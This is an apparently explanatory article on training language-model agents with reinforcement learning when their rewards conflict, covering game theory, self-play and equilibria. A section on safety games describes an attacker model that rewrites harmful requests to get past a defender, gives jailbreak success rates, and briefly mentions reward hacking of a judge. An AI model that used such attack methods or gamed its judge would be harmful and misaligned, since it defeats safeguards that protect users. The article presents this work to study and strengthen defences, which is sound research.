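# Reinforcement learning for language-model agents with competing or partly conflicting goals

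## How training changes when agents' rewards conflict

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a rule or a judge scores the result with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. AI developers use this method to teach large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to solve mathematics problems, write code and use tools. A language-model agent is a large language model that works over many steps. At each step, it reads the situation, writes a message or calls a tool, and receives the result.

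When agents work as a team, the developer can score the team's result and give every agent that score. Two agents negotiating a price, one for the buyer and one for the seller, have no common score, because any money one saves is lost by the other. Most real cases fall between these two. For example, two shops' pricing agents compete for customers, but both lose from a price war. The training formulas look almost the same in all these cases, but the agents can learn opposite behavior.

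### From reward to behaviour

A policy is a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. A language model is already one. Given a text x, it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the probability of a whole reply y is the product of these:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the probabilities. The policy gradient is the direction of change in which the expected reward J rises fastest:

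∇J = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here sₜ is what the model sees at step t, aₜ is what it does, and E means an average over many runs. The term ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely. The factor A, the advantage, sets how hard to push and in which direction:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the average total reward that follows action a in situation s, and V is the average of Q over all the actions the policy might take there. Training makes an action more likely when its Q is above V and less likely when it is below.

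Nobody knows Q and V exactly for a language model, so the algorithm has to estimate the advantage. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict V. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without one. It samples K replies to the same prompt, scores them all and compares each with the group:

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

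Most of the multi-agent papers that Zhang (2026) surveyed in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* use GRPO by default because it is simple. But GRPO is hard to use in games with many turns, because each turn creates a new prompt and drawing K new samples at every turn soon takes too much compute. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, instead play K complete games from the same random seed, so that the random elements are the same in every game. They then compare each game's return with the average of the other K − 1.

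### One reward function for each agent

The standard model of several agents acting over time is the Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of possible actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state once everyone has acted, and a probability for each starting state. It also has one reward function rᵢ per agent. Agent i tries to raise its own expected return,

Jᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, a¹ₜ, …, aⁿₜ) ],

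where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The important detail is the list of policies in the brackets. An agent's return depends on what its co-players do (a co-player is any other agent in the interaction, whether rival, partner or both), but the agent can change only its own policy.

What kind of game this is depends on how the reward functions relate:

- With a shared reward, r₁ = r₂ = … = rₙ, and whatever helps one agent helps all.
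- In a two-player zero-sum game, r₁ = −r₂. Chess is one, if a win counts 1 and a loss −1.
- In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Bargaining is the usual example, since both sides want a deal but not the same deal.

A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does.

### A prisoner's dilemma, worked through

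In the prisoner's dilemma, the smallest social dilemma, two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the agent's reward and the second is the other player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let the agent cooperate with probability p and the other player with probability q. Weighting the four cells by how often they come up gives the agent's expected reward:

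J₁ = 3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq

The agent's expected reward has slope −(1 + q) in p, where p is the agent's probability of cooperating and q is the other player's. This slope is always between −2 and −1 because, as the table shows, defection earns 2 more than cooperation against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. The policy gradient therefore lowers p until the agent always defects, whatever the other player does.

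Now suppose the trainer gives each agent the sum of both rewards. The other player's expected reward is J₂ = 1 − q + 4p − pq, so the sum is 2 + 3p + 3q − 2pq. Its slope in p is 3 − 2q, which lies between 1 and 3. Because the slope is always positive, the same algorithm on the same game trains the agent to cooperate every time.

In GRPO, replacing an agent's own reward with the sum of both players' rewards can reverse which action training favors. If the agent cooperates in two of four samples and defects in the other two, against a player who cooperates, its own rewards are 3, 3, 5 and 5. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 1, so cooperation gets an advantage of −1 and defection gets +1. The summed rewards are 6, 6, 5 and 5, with mean 5.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so cooperation gets +1 and defection gets −1.

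An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards keeps cooperating with a player who always defects, because 3 − 2q is positive even when q = 0. It collects 0 while the other player collects 5. That may be fine inside one company's team of agents, but it is a poor way to train an agent that will meet strangers. Piche and colleagues likewise argue that other rational agents will exploit unconditional cooperators.

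### Nash equilibrium, and why there may be several

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. In symbols, writing π₋ᵢ for everyone's policy except agent i's, the policies π* are an equilibrium if

Jᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*) for every agent i and every alternative πᵢ.

*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "deviation gain" for the amount a player could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The sum of these gains over all players is called exploitability. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no player has a positive deviation gain. When both players of the prisoner's dilemma cooperate, each could gain 2 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. When both defect, a player who switches to cooperation loses 1. Mutual defection is the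 game's only Nash equilibrium, but it gives each player a reward of 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3, so a stable outcome can be worse for every player than an unstable one.

Hao and colleagues define a mixed-motive reward as α times the agent's private payoff plus 1 − α times a collective payoff. If the collective payoff is the summed reward, the slope in p is 3 − 2q − α(4 − q). The agent always learns to cooperate when α is below 1/3 and always learns to defect when α is above 3/4. Between those values, what it learns depends on how often the co-player cooperates. At α = 1/2, for example, the slope is 1 − 1.5q, so the agent learns to cooperate if the co-player cooperates less than two thirds of the time and to defect if the co-player cooperates more than that.

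This half-and-half game has an equilibrium in which the first player cooperates and the second defects, another with the roles reversed, and a third in which each cooperates with probability 2/3. Two separate learners that start almost alike will diverge, and a tiny initial difference determines which gets 5 in the original payoffs and which gets 0. A report that training found an equilibrium should therefore include which one it found and whether a different starting point would have led to another.

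### What else changes when the others learn too

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the environment follows fixed rules. This holds when the opponent is fixed, meaning that it does not learn during the run, but not when a co-player is learning, because the agent's earlier advantage estimates were based on a policy that the co-player no longer follows. This problem is called non-stationarity. Naive multi-agent training ignores it. Each agent maximises its own reward with an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment.

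In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma this does no extra harm, since the slope has the same sign for every q. In matching pennies, the sign of each player's slope depends on what the other player does. Two players each show a coin, and the first wins 1 from the second if the faces match and loses 1 if they differ. If they show heads with probabilities p and q, the first player's expected reward is (2p − 1)(2q − 1) and the second's is the negative of that. The slopes are 2(2q − 1) for the first player and −2(2p − 1) for the second. The only equilibrium is p = q = 1/2. Even though each player follows its own gradient correctly, with very small steps they circle that point at a constant distance and never reach it, and with larger steps they spiral away.

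A rising reward is decent evidence of progress in single-agent training, but the learning curve also loses this meaning when agents' rewards conflict. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma start with cooperation probabilities p = q = 0.9, where each expects a reward of 2.89. If both follow their own gradients down to 0.1, each expects only 1.29, even though every small step was an improvement against the co-player's current policy. Piche and colleagues found the same shift towards greedy play in trained language models.

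In zero-sum games, rewards from self-play are a poor measure of progress. The model plays against current or earlier copies of itself, and two identical copies earn 0 on average however much the model has improved. A rise in one side's score could mean that it got better, that the other side got worse, or that the model learned a trick that works only against its latest version. Agents trained by basic self-play can do well against their recent versions and badly against older ones, so Piche and colleagues save earlier versions and use them as some of the opponents. A more convincing test uses the same set of opponents throughout training, preferably including some that the model never trains against.

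In self-play, a single set of weights plays both sides. The two sides' rewards in a zero-sum game always add up to 0, so maximising the total would give no gradient. The algorithm has to credit each side's actions with that side's reward only. If the first mover wins 60% of games between equals, using a shared average reward as the baseline makes the first mover's ordinary moves look good and the second mover's look bad. SPIRAL, a system that trains language models by self-play on zero-sum games, therefore computes the advantage separately for each role. Zhang reports that, according to the 2026 paper *Dr. MAS*, plain GRPO becomes unstable with several agents unless each agent's advantages are normalised separately.

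Sharing weights can change where training settles. In the half-and-half game above, a single policy that plays both seats without knowing which one it has must keep p equal to q, so it settles at 2/3 and cannot reach the lopsided equilibria that two separate learners reach. A language model does not have this limit if its prompt states which seat it is playing.

### Published training is mostly for teams

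All this matters more because research on groups of language-model agents doesn't seem to deal mainly with conflicting rewards. Zhang collected 84 works up to May 2026, of which 33 have no reward type because they are benchmarks, product documents and other background. The other 51 divide by reward type as follows.

| Reward type in Zhang's collection | Works | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
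| Hybrid | 15 | a weighted mix of the other types |
| Shared | 10 | the team's final result |
| Orchestration | 7 | how well the work was split up and run, such as speed gained |
| Verifier | 6 | the verdict of a checking program or model |
| Individual | 4 | each agent's own result |
| Debate | 4 | the outcome of an exchange between agents |
| Role | 3 | a standard specific to the agent's role |
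| Process | 2 | the quality of intermediate steps |

None of the 40 works that Zhang lists as focal entries on language-model agents is tagged as using individual rewards. The four entries with that tag are older work, such as the 1994 paper on Markov games. Giving each agent a separate reward also doesn't imply that their goals conflict. SHARP, one of the hybrids, adds to the team's reward an estimate of how much each agent contributed to it (its Shapley value, the average of what it adds to every possible sub-team). This addresses free-riding, where an idle agent receives the same reward as a busy one, but the agents still share the same goal.

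Three of the 40 papers clearly involve competition. SPIRAL and MARSHAL train models by self-play on games, though MARSHAL also includes cooperative games, and MAGIC trains an attacking model against a defending one for safety. In a few others, one model poses problems for another to solve, which may involve some rivalry.

Zhang chose the works by hand and warns that these counts do not measure the whole field. The selection probably leans towards teams, because the search terms included "credit assignment", "orchestration" and "agent swarm", and the representative list has nothing about self-play, bargaining or games. Three in 40 is therefore likely too low an estimate for the field, though a better search seems unlikely to reverse the majority.

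There is less evidence from industry, and the best of it comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. The Kimi Team's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an orchestrator that splits a task into parts, creates sub-agents and assigns them the parts. Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the algorithm treats their output as observations from the environment. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares this to a football team on which only the coach is trained.

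The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because without it the orchestrator tended to do everything alone. The second rewards completed subtasks, to stop the orchestrator from creating useless sub-agents just to collect the first reward. The last term scores the result of the task. The weights on the first two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, so in the end only the task result counts. On broad search tasks, the swarm was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

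The Kimi Team chose not to train all the agents together because of instability and the difficulty of assigning credit. Whether an answer is right does not establish how well each sub-agent did. Freezing the sub-agents very nearly satisfies the assumption in single-agent training that the environment stays fixed, apart from a planned change from small sub-agents to larger ones. This is sensible engineering, but it avoids the difficulties of training several learners at once and involves no conflict of interest.

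Other public records give less detail. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both run several coding agents in parallel, and Zhang found that the companies' public material describes how the products work but does not disclose whether reinforcement learning trains the coordination. Moonshot AI's later launch post, *Kimi K3* (July 2026), mentions an analysis by more than 20 sub-agents at once but does not explain how the model learned to coordinate them. It leaves further training details to a technical report.

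Companies have shown large teams of agents working toward one goal. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that together reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), current agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear answer, but have trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals. Training on shared rewards could be part of the reason, but companies disclose so little about that training that nobody outside them can check.

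## Training towards an equilibrium in matrix games and in a safety game

A Nash equilibrium is an unusually good training target in a two-player zero-sum game. It guarantees each player a minimum average result whatever the opponent does, and that minimum is the same for every equilibrium of the game. Two published projects aim directly at an equilibrium. The first trains a model to solve games given as payoff tables, where a short program can check how close each answer is to an equilibrium. The second trains a chatbot against an attacker that tries to make it misbehave, a setting where nobody can run an exact check.

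### Exploitability in a table of payoffs

A matrix game is a zero-sum game written as a table A. One player picks row i and the other picks column j. The row player then receives the number Aᵢⱼ and the column player loses it. Both may randomise, so a strategy is a list of probabilities, p for the rows and q for the columns, and the row player's expected reward is pᵀAq. Exploitability, the sum of the two players' deviation gains, is then:

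exploitability = [maxᵢ (Aq)ᵢ − pᵀAq] + [pᵀAq − minⱼ (pᵀA)ⱼ] = maxᵢ (Aq)ᵢ − minⱼ (pᵀA)ⱼ

Here (Aq)ᵢ is the row player's average payoff from playing row i against q, and (pᵀA)ⱼ is the row player's average payoff from playing p when the column player always picks j.

Suppose that in matching pennies the row player shows heads with probability 0.7 and the column player with probability 0.5. Heads and tails both earn the row player an average of 0 against an even mix, so the row player can't gain by changing strategy. The column player could show tails every time, winning 70% of the rounds and losing 30%, for an average gain of 0.4 per round. The exploitability is therefore 0.4.

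*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides this number by twice the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs, so that games with different stakes can be compared. In matching pennies the divisor is 4, which gives 0.1. The paper counts an answer as a success only if the result is below 0.10, so this pair of strategies narrowly fails.

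### Teaching a model to solve anonymous games

Nie and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, matrix games with random payoffs and no names or story. The model had to write out the probability of each action for both players. Before training, it did well on textbook games such as the prisoner's dilemma, but it solved only 34% of the random 2×2 games, 18% of the 3×3 games and 2% of the 5×5 games. Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered the 2×2 figure to 10%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the model has memorized the answers to famous games and does not compute them.

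They then trained it in two ways, using fresh random 2×2 and 3×3 games at every step. In the first, the model learned to imitate equilibria computed by a standard solver. In the second, the model wrote eight answers per game without seeing a solution, and GRPO trained it using a reward of 1 minus each answer's normalised exploitability. The table shows the percentage of games solved, averaged over three training runs for the trained models. The "safest single action" rule is a simple baseline in which each player always takes the action with the best worst-case payoff.

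| Method | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, best of four answers | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Safest single action | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |
| Imitation, best of four answers | 100 | 97 | 61 | 32 |
| Imitation, first answer | 100 | 84 | 33 | 12 |
| Exploitability reward, best of four answers | 85 | 66 | 37 | 18 |
| Exploitability reward, first answer | 77 | 50 | 21 | 7 |

Both methods carried over to games larger than any in training. Imitation solved 61% of 5×5 games and the exploitability reward solved 37% on average, but these figures come from drawing four answers and keeping the one with the lowest exploitability. With only one answer, the model does a little over half as well. The exploitability reward's three runs also varied widely, solving 58%, 40% and 14% of the 5×5 games. The best run came close to imitation, and the worst did half as well as the simple rule.

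In theory, a model trained on exploitability might cope better with unfamiliar payoffs than one trained to imitate a solver, because a solver's answer can jump when payoffs change slightly. If the payoffs in matching pennies are multiplied by a tiny number, the only equilibrium is still an even mix, but if they are multiplied by zero, every strategy is an equilibrium and a solver may return "always heads". An imitator has to copy such jumps. The exploitability of a fixed pair of strategies has no jumps, and Nie and colleagues prove that before normalisation it changes by at most twice the largest change in any payoff. In one run, the model trained on exploitability solved 83% of 8×8 games with a different distribution of payoffs, against 50% for imitation. Over three runs the advantage disappeared, with an average of 36% against 49%.

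Both methods nearly always fail on 12×12 games, and not only because the table is long. The imitation-trained model solved 95% of 12×12 games made by adding actions that no sensible player would use to a 3×3 game, but only about 1% of ordinary 12×12 games. It seems to have learned a real but limited computation, in which it discards bad actions and solves the small game that remains.

In both methods, the model writes both players' strategies and receives a single score for the pair, so its reward contains no conflict between the players. It therefore learns to solve games more than to play them. Nie and colleagues chose this design partly because the model would learn nothing from one obvious self-play alternative.

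### How a zero-sum reward can cancel itself

In that alternative, the trainer scores each output yₖ twice, once in the row player's role, for a reward of rₖ, and once in the column player's, for −rₖ. All the scores go into one GRPO group. With G outputs there are 2G scores, and their mean is exactly 0. Their standard deviation is

σ = √[(r₁² + … + r_G²) / G]

so the output has an advantage of rₖ/σ in one role and −rₖ/σ in the other. Both numbers multiply the same gradient, because they belong to the same text:

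(rₖ/σ) · ∇ log π(yₖ) + (−rₖ/σ) · ∇ log π(yₖ) = 0

If two outputs have row rewards of 1 and 7, the group of rewards is 1, 7, −1, −7, with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The first output gets advantages of 0.2 and −0.2, and the second gets 1.4 and −1.4. Training therefore raises and lowers the probability of each output by the same amount. This happens in every batch, so more data does not help. Only the KL penalty still affects the model. This standard term penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one it started as.

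Nie and colleagues say that the result does not apply to separate copies of the policy or to "asymmetric normalization groups". But splitting the group by role does not avoid the result if one text still fills both roles. The text's row advantage is then (rₖ − r̄)/σ, where r̄ is the mean row reward and σ is now the spread of the row rewards, and its column advantage is the negative of that, so the two still sum to zero. Each role needs to produce its own text, with its own gradient, as in ordinary turn-based self-play. *MARSHAL* (2025) and *GameSmith* (2026) use this kind of self-play and also give each seat a separate baseline.

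Group comparison can cancel out a penalty for exploitability in a similar way. If every sampled game in a group receives the same penalty, each reward and the group mean fall by the same amount, so the advantages do not change. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) avoids this by testing each sampled game against a newly drawn opponent, so the penalties differ.

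### An attacker and a defender

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turns chatbot safety into a zero-sum game. In its system, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request to make it harder to judge, and the defender answers the rewritten request. A separate judge model labels whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. The game includes harmless requests because a defender that received only harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

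In the idealised game, the attacker's policy π_A produces a prompt x and the defender's policy π_D produces a reply y. The judge's reward r is −1 for an unsafe reply and 0 or more for a safe one:

min over π_A, max over π_D, of E[ r(x, y) ]

The theorem is that if the two policies are at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some prompt gets an unsafe reply. The attacker could send that prompt every time, giving the defender a reward of −1. At equilibrium, the attacker must already do at least that well, so the defender's average reward is −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing every prompt, so the policies are not at an equilibrium.

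This depends on refusal always being available and never scoring below 0, and on the judge, since "safe" means only that the judge approves. It also assumes that the defender has one fixed reply to each prompt, whereas language models sample their replies. With sampling, the same argument shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose the best reply to the attacker's usual prompts is a plain refusal, worth 0. The defender could then answer some other prompt well half the time, for 1, and harmfully half the time, for −1. The average is 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to that prompt, and the defender can be in equilibrium while often being unsafe on it.

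The scoring that Liu and colleagues actually use closes this gap. The defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its reply is harmless, and another depending on whether it correctly refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one. The attacker gets the negative of both. A perfect reply therefore earns the same top score on every prompt. If the defender can reply perfectly to the attacker's usual prompts, it does so at equilibrium. The attacker would then switch to any prompt where the defender's average score was lower, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium.

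Other parts of the reward weaken the guarantee. Both roles earn a bonus for the right format, and the attacker also gains, for example, 1 unit if its rewritten request stays in the original category, harmful or harmless, and loses 1 if it does not. These bonuses are not subtracted from the defender's reward, so the full game is no longer zero-sum. If a prompt would win the attacker 1.5 more from the defender but change the category, sending it would lower the attacker's bonus by 2. The attacker therefore does not send it, and the defender can stay unsafe on it at equilibrium. Liu and colleagues address this by treating the bonuses as rules about which policies are allowed. The guarantee then covers only allowed attackers, and bonuses of limited size enforce the rules only approximately. They also state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach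 one.

The measured gains are nevertheless large. Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-14B, the table compares self-play with training the defender alone on a fixed set of prompts. Both versions were also trained on examples of ordinary conversation.

| Test, in % | Before | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, WildGuardTest | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
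| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Successful attacks, DAN | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6 | 96.9 | 96.3 |

Without the conversation examples, self-play cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak further, to 27.2%, but the model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. With the examples, the win rate was 38.1%.

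Training both sides also kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender ended up using a single tactic in 86% of its attempts, while in self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. The safety gains also appeared under judges not used in training, so they do not seem to come from reward hacking, in which a model earns higher reward by exploiting the judge's errors.

The trained pair is still some way from the equilibrium in the theorem. The defender's rate of harmless replies in training settled near 100%, yet more than a third of the WildJailbreak prompts worked on the 14-billion-parameter model. An attacker that sent those prompts would do better than the trained one, which could not happen at an equilibrium. Attacks spread over several turns, which the one-turn game does not include, succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

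Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that safety is not a zero-sum game. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good answer nor a good refusal. The risk is slightly different under Liu and colleagues' labels, where gibberish would probably count as harmless and as no refusal, so a defender could earn full reward for it on harmless requests. The conversation examples guard against this.

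In Paulus and colleagues' own design, AdvGame, the attacker earns reward when the defender answers a harmful request helpfully or deflects a harmless one. They use separate models for the two roles because they consider a model that can write attacks unsafe as a defender. Each model's objective also includes a KL penalty with weight β. Paulus and colleagues show that this gives the game exactly one equilibrium if the reply to each prompt can be adjusted independently, which is not quite possible in a real network.

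The penalty also moves the equilibrium, which is unique but not perfectly safe. The defender's best policy for a prompt multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the reference model replies harmfully 20% of the time and a safe reply scores 2 points more than a harmful one, the equilibrium defender is still harmful about 3% of the time at β = 1 and about 0.5% at β = 0.5.

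### Why training may not settle at an equilibrium

A classic guarantee for zero-sum games applies to the players' average strategies. A player's regret after T rounds is how much more it would have earned with the best single fixed strategy. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the exploitability of the players' average strategies equals the sum of their regrets divided by T. If two players each have a regret of 10 after 100 rounds, their average strategies have an exploitability of 0.2. If each regret has grown to 100 after 10,000 rounds, the exploitability is 0.02. Standard learning algorithms keep regret growing about this slowly, so the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium.

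The strategies the players actually use may not converge to an equilibrium, even when their average does. In matching pennies, a player that drifts from 90% heads to 50%, then to 10% and back to 50% averages an even mix. But an opponent that knows the player is at 90% can win an expected 0.8 per round. This matters for language models because developers release the last version from training. Averaging the weights of all versions does not average their behavior, since a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. To play the average strategy, a developer would have to keep the old versions and pick one at random for each game.

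Researchers have therefore looked for last-iterate convergence, in which the current strategies themselves approach equilibrium. One technique counts the latest feedback twice, and another adds a penalty much like the KL term. With Cai and colleagues' method, exploitability after T rounds falls in proportion to 1/T if each player learns what every action would have earned. If each player sees only the reward for the action it took, as is usual in language-model training, the proven rate is about T^(−1/5). At that rate, halving exploitability takes 32 times as many rounds. These proofs also assume that each player can adjust its action probabilities directly, which a network with shared weights cannot do.

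Developers can apply such methods to a game between possible answers, where the answer that more people prefer wins. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) points out that a model at the equilibrium of this game wins at least half of its comparisons with any other model, but may always give the majority's favorite answer. In that case, asking it for more answers does not help anyone in the minority.

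Outside zero-sum games, even the guarantee about averages does not hold in general. Different equilibria can also give the players very different rewards, as in the half-and-half prisoner's dilemma, so knowing that players have reached an equilibrium tells us less about how well they do. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proved that in some games no learning rule can converge to the equilibria. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) narrows that result, whose proof used a game with exact numerical ties and a demanding definition of convergence. Without ties, some rules always converge, including the very simple one of choosing an equilibrium and moving straight towards it.

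However, taking even one step requires finding an equilibrium first, and no fast method for that exists unless the problem classes P and PPAD are the same, which computer scientists believe they are not. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that, under the same condition, no rule with quickly computed steps can always converge, but they have proved this only for some kinds of rule. After seven decades of attempts, nobody knows a quickly computed rule that reaches equilibrium in all games. The known guarantees cover special classes, such as two-player zero-sum games and games in which one player has only two actions.

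### Can reasoning replace training?

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that models can approach equilibrium without special training if they play the same game many times. In Kang's procedure, an agent keeps a list of strategies the opponent might be using and updates their probabilities after each round. It then samples one and plays the best response to it. Kang proves that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game, provided that the opponent's true strategy is on the list and that play eventually rules out every alternative that calls for a different response. The theorem doesn't cover games where every equilibrium needs randomisation, which include rock-paper-scissors, matching pennies and many of the tables that Nie and colleagues used.

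Kang tested Qwen 3.5-27B against copies of itself in five games of at least 200 rounds. With its reasoning switched off, the model always ended up playing an equilibrium action in four of the games and never did in the fifth. This test is lenient, because both mutual defection and mutual cooperation count as equilibria in the prisoner's dilemma. When only one particular cooperative pattern counted, the plain model and a version that predicted the opponent's next move before acting both scored 0% in all five games. The full procedure, which used extra code to simulate the candidate strategies, scored 99.5% to 100%. All the agents' prompts described the cooperative strategy and told them to expect it from the opponent, so the results show that the procedure can carry out a suggested equilibrium, but not which equilibrium the agents would choose unaided.

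Payoffs alone don't show whether untrained models play an equilibrium. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play one-shot games after telling each that the other player was the same model. They scored total payoffs on a scale where 0 is the total at the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best possible total. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 in nearly every type of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma and two others. A score above 0 in the prisoner's dilemma requires some cooperation, so the models earned more than the equilibrium payoff there by departing from the equilibrium.

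## Self-play on two-player language games

In most of the games discussed so far, each player acts once and then sees the result. Board games, card games and negotiations run over many turns, and exploitability is hard to compute for a model that writes free text at every turn. Researchers who train language models on such games mostly use self-play and judge the result by win rates. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model trained only on three simple games also did better on mathematics tests.

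### One model in both seats

SPIRAL's games are tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one card from a deck of three and decides whether to bet, call or fold. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade tokens such as wood and gold, which they value differently. Trades can benefit both players, which would normally make the game mixed-motive, but the reward depends only on who ends up ahead, which makes it zero-sum. A trade that adds 3 to the value of each side's holdings doesn't change who is ahead, so the model has no reason to prefer deals that are good for both.

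Each game runs as follows:

1. A program picks one of the three games and sets up the starting position.
2. The model reads the position and a note saying which seat it is playing, then writes out its reasoning and a move.
3. The program extracts the move, updates the position and gives the turn to the other seat, which the same model plays.
4. When the game ends, the winner's seat gets 1 and the loser's gets −1, or both get 0 for a draw. No earlier move earns anything.

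The algorithm then computes an advantage for each seat. Liu, Yu and colleagues call their method role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE). It keeps one baseline b for every combination of game G and seat p, and updates it after each game:

b(G, p) ← 0.95 · b(G, p) + 0.05 · R(p)

A(G, p) = R(p) − b(G, p)

R(p) is the seat's final reward, and every reply the model wrote in that seat gets the same advantage. The model writes separate text in each seat, so the updates from the two seats don't cancel.

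### Why each seat needs its own baseline

By the end of training, the first player won 62.4% of SPIRAL's self-play games and the second player won 37.6%. The first player's average reward was therefore 0.248 and the second's was −0.248. In a zero-sum game, the average reward across both players is always 0, so subtracting a shared baseline has no effect. The table shows the resulting advantages.

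| Result | Shared baseline | Separate baselines |
|---|---|---|
| First player wins | +1 | +0.752 |
| First player loses | −1 | −1.248 |
| Second player wins | +1 | +1.248 |
| Second player loses | −1 | −0.752 |

Under the shared baseline, the first player's advantage averages +0.248. This offset does no harm over a very large number of games, because it applies equally to every sampled move and its effects on the policy cancel out. In a batch of 128 samples, they don't cancel exactly, so training reinforces whatever the first player happened to do. Using a separate baseline for each player brings both players' average advantages to 0.

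Liu, Yu and colleagues compared RAE with training that used no baseline. Without a baseline, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within 100 to 200 training steps, until it wrote little more than "bet". Its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. With RAE, it kept writing well over 1,000 characters and its scores rose.

The paper attributes the collapse to noisy gradients, but the benefit of moving first may not fully explain it. When the first player wins 62.4% of the time, using a separate baseline for each player reduces the average squared advantage, a rough measure of the noise, only from 1 to 0.94. If the first player won 90% of the time, it would fall to 0.36. The collapse makes more sense if some of the games were much more lopsided than the overall win rate.

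### Self-play against fixed opponents

In self-play, the opponent improves along with the model. To test whether this matters, Liu, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker against different opponents and averaged its scores on eight mathematics and reasoning tests. The model scored 34.0 before training, 43.4 after self-play, 33.4 after training against a fixed Gemini model, and 29.6 after training against a fixed Mistral model. Training against an opponent that moved at random failed completely.

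They argue that the model learns tricks that work against one opponent. It won no games against Gemini at step 16 and 62.5% at step 384, but its reasoning did not improve elsewhere. A model that loses every game also learns very little, because its baseline approaches −1 and its advantages approach 0. Self-play avoids this by producing about as many wins as losses from the start.

*MARSHAL* also compares self-play with training against a fixed expert. A model trained on tic-tac-toe against a fixed expert scored higher than the self-play model at tic-tac-toe (88 versus 75 when moving first) but lower at Connect Four (20 versus 31). A model trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed expert scored exactly 0 in all five other games. It seems more likely that this model could no longer produce usable moves than that it had learned a narrow strategy, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of a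 changing opponent.

### What the gains on mathematics show

The next table gives average scores on the same eight tests after training on all three games. The imitation column shows a control model trained to copy 25,000 winning games played by the larger Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
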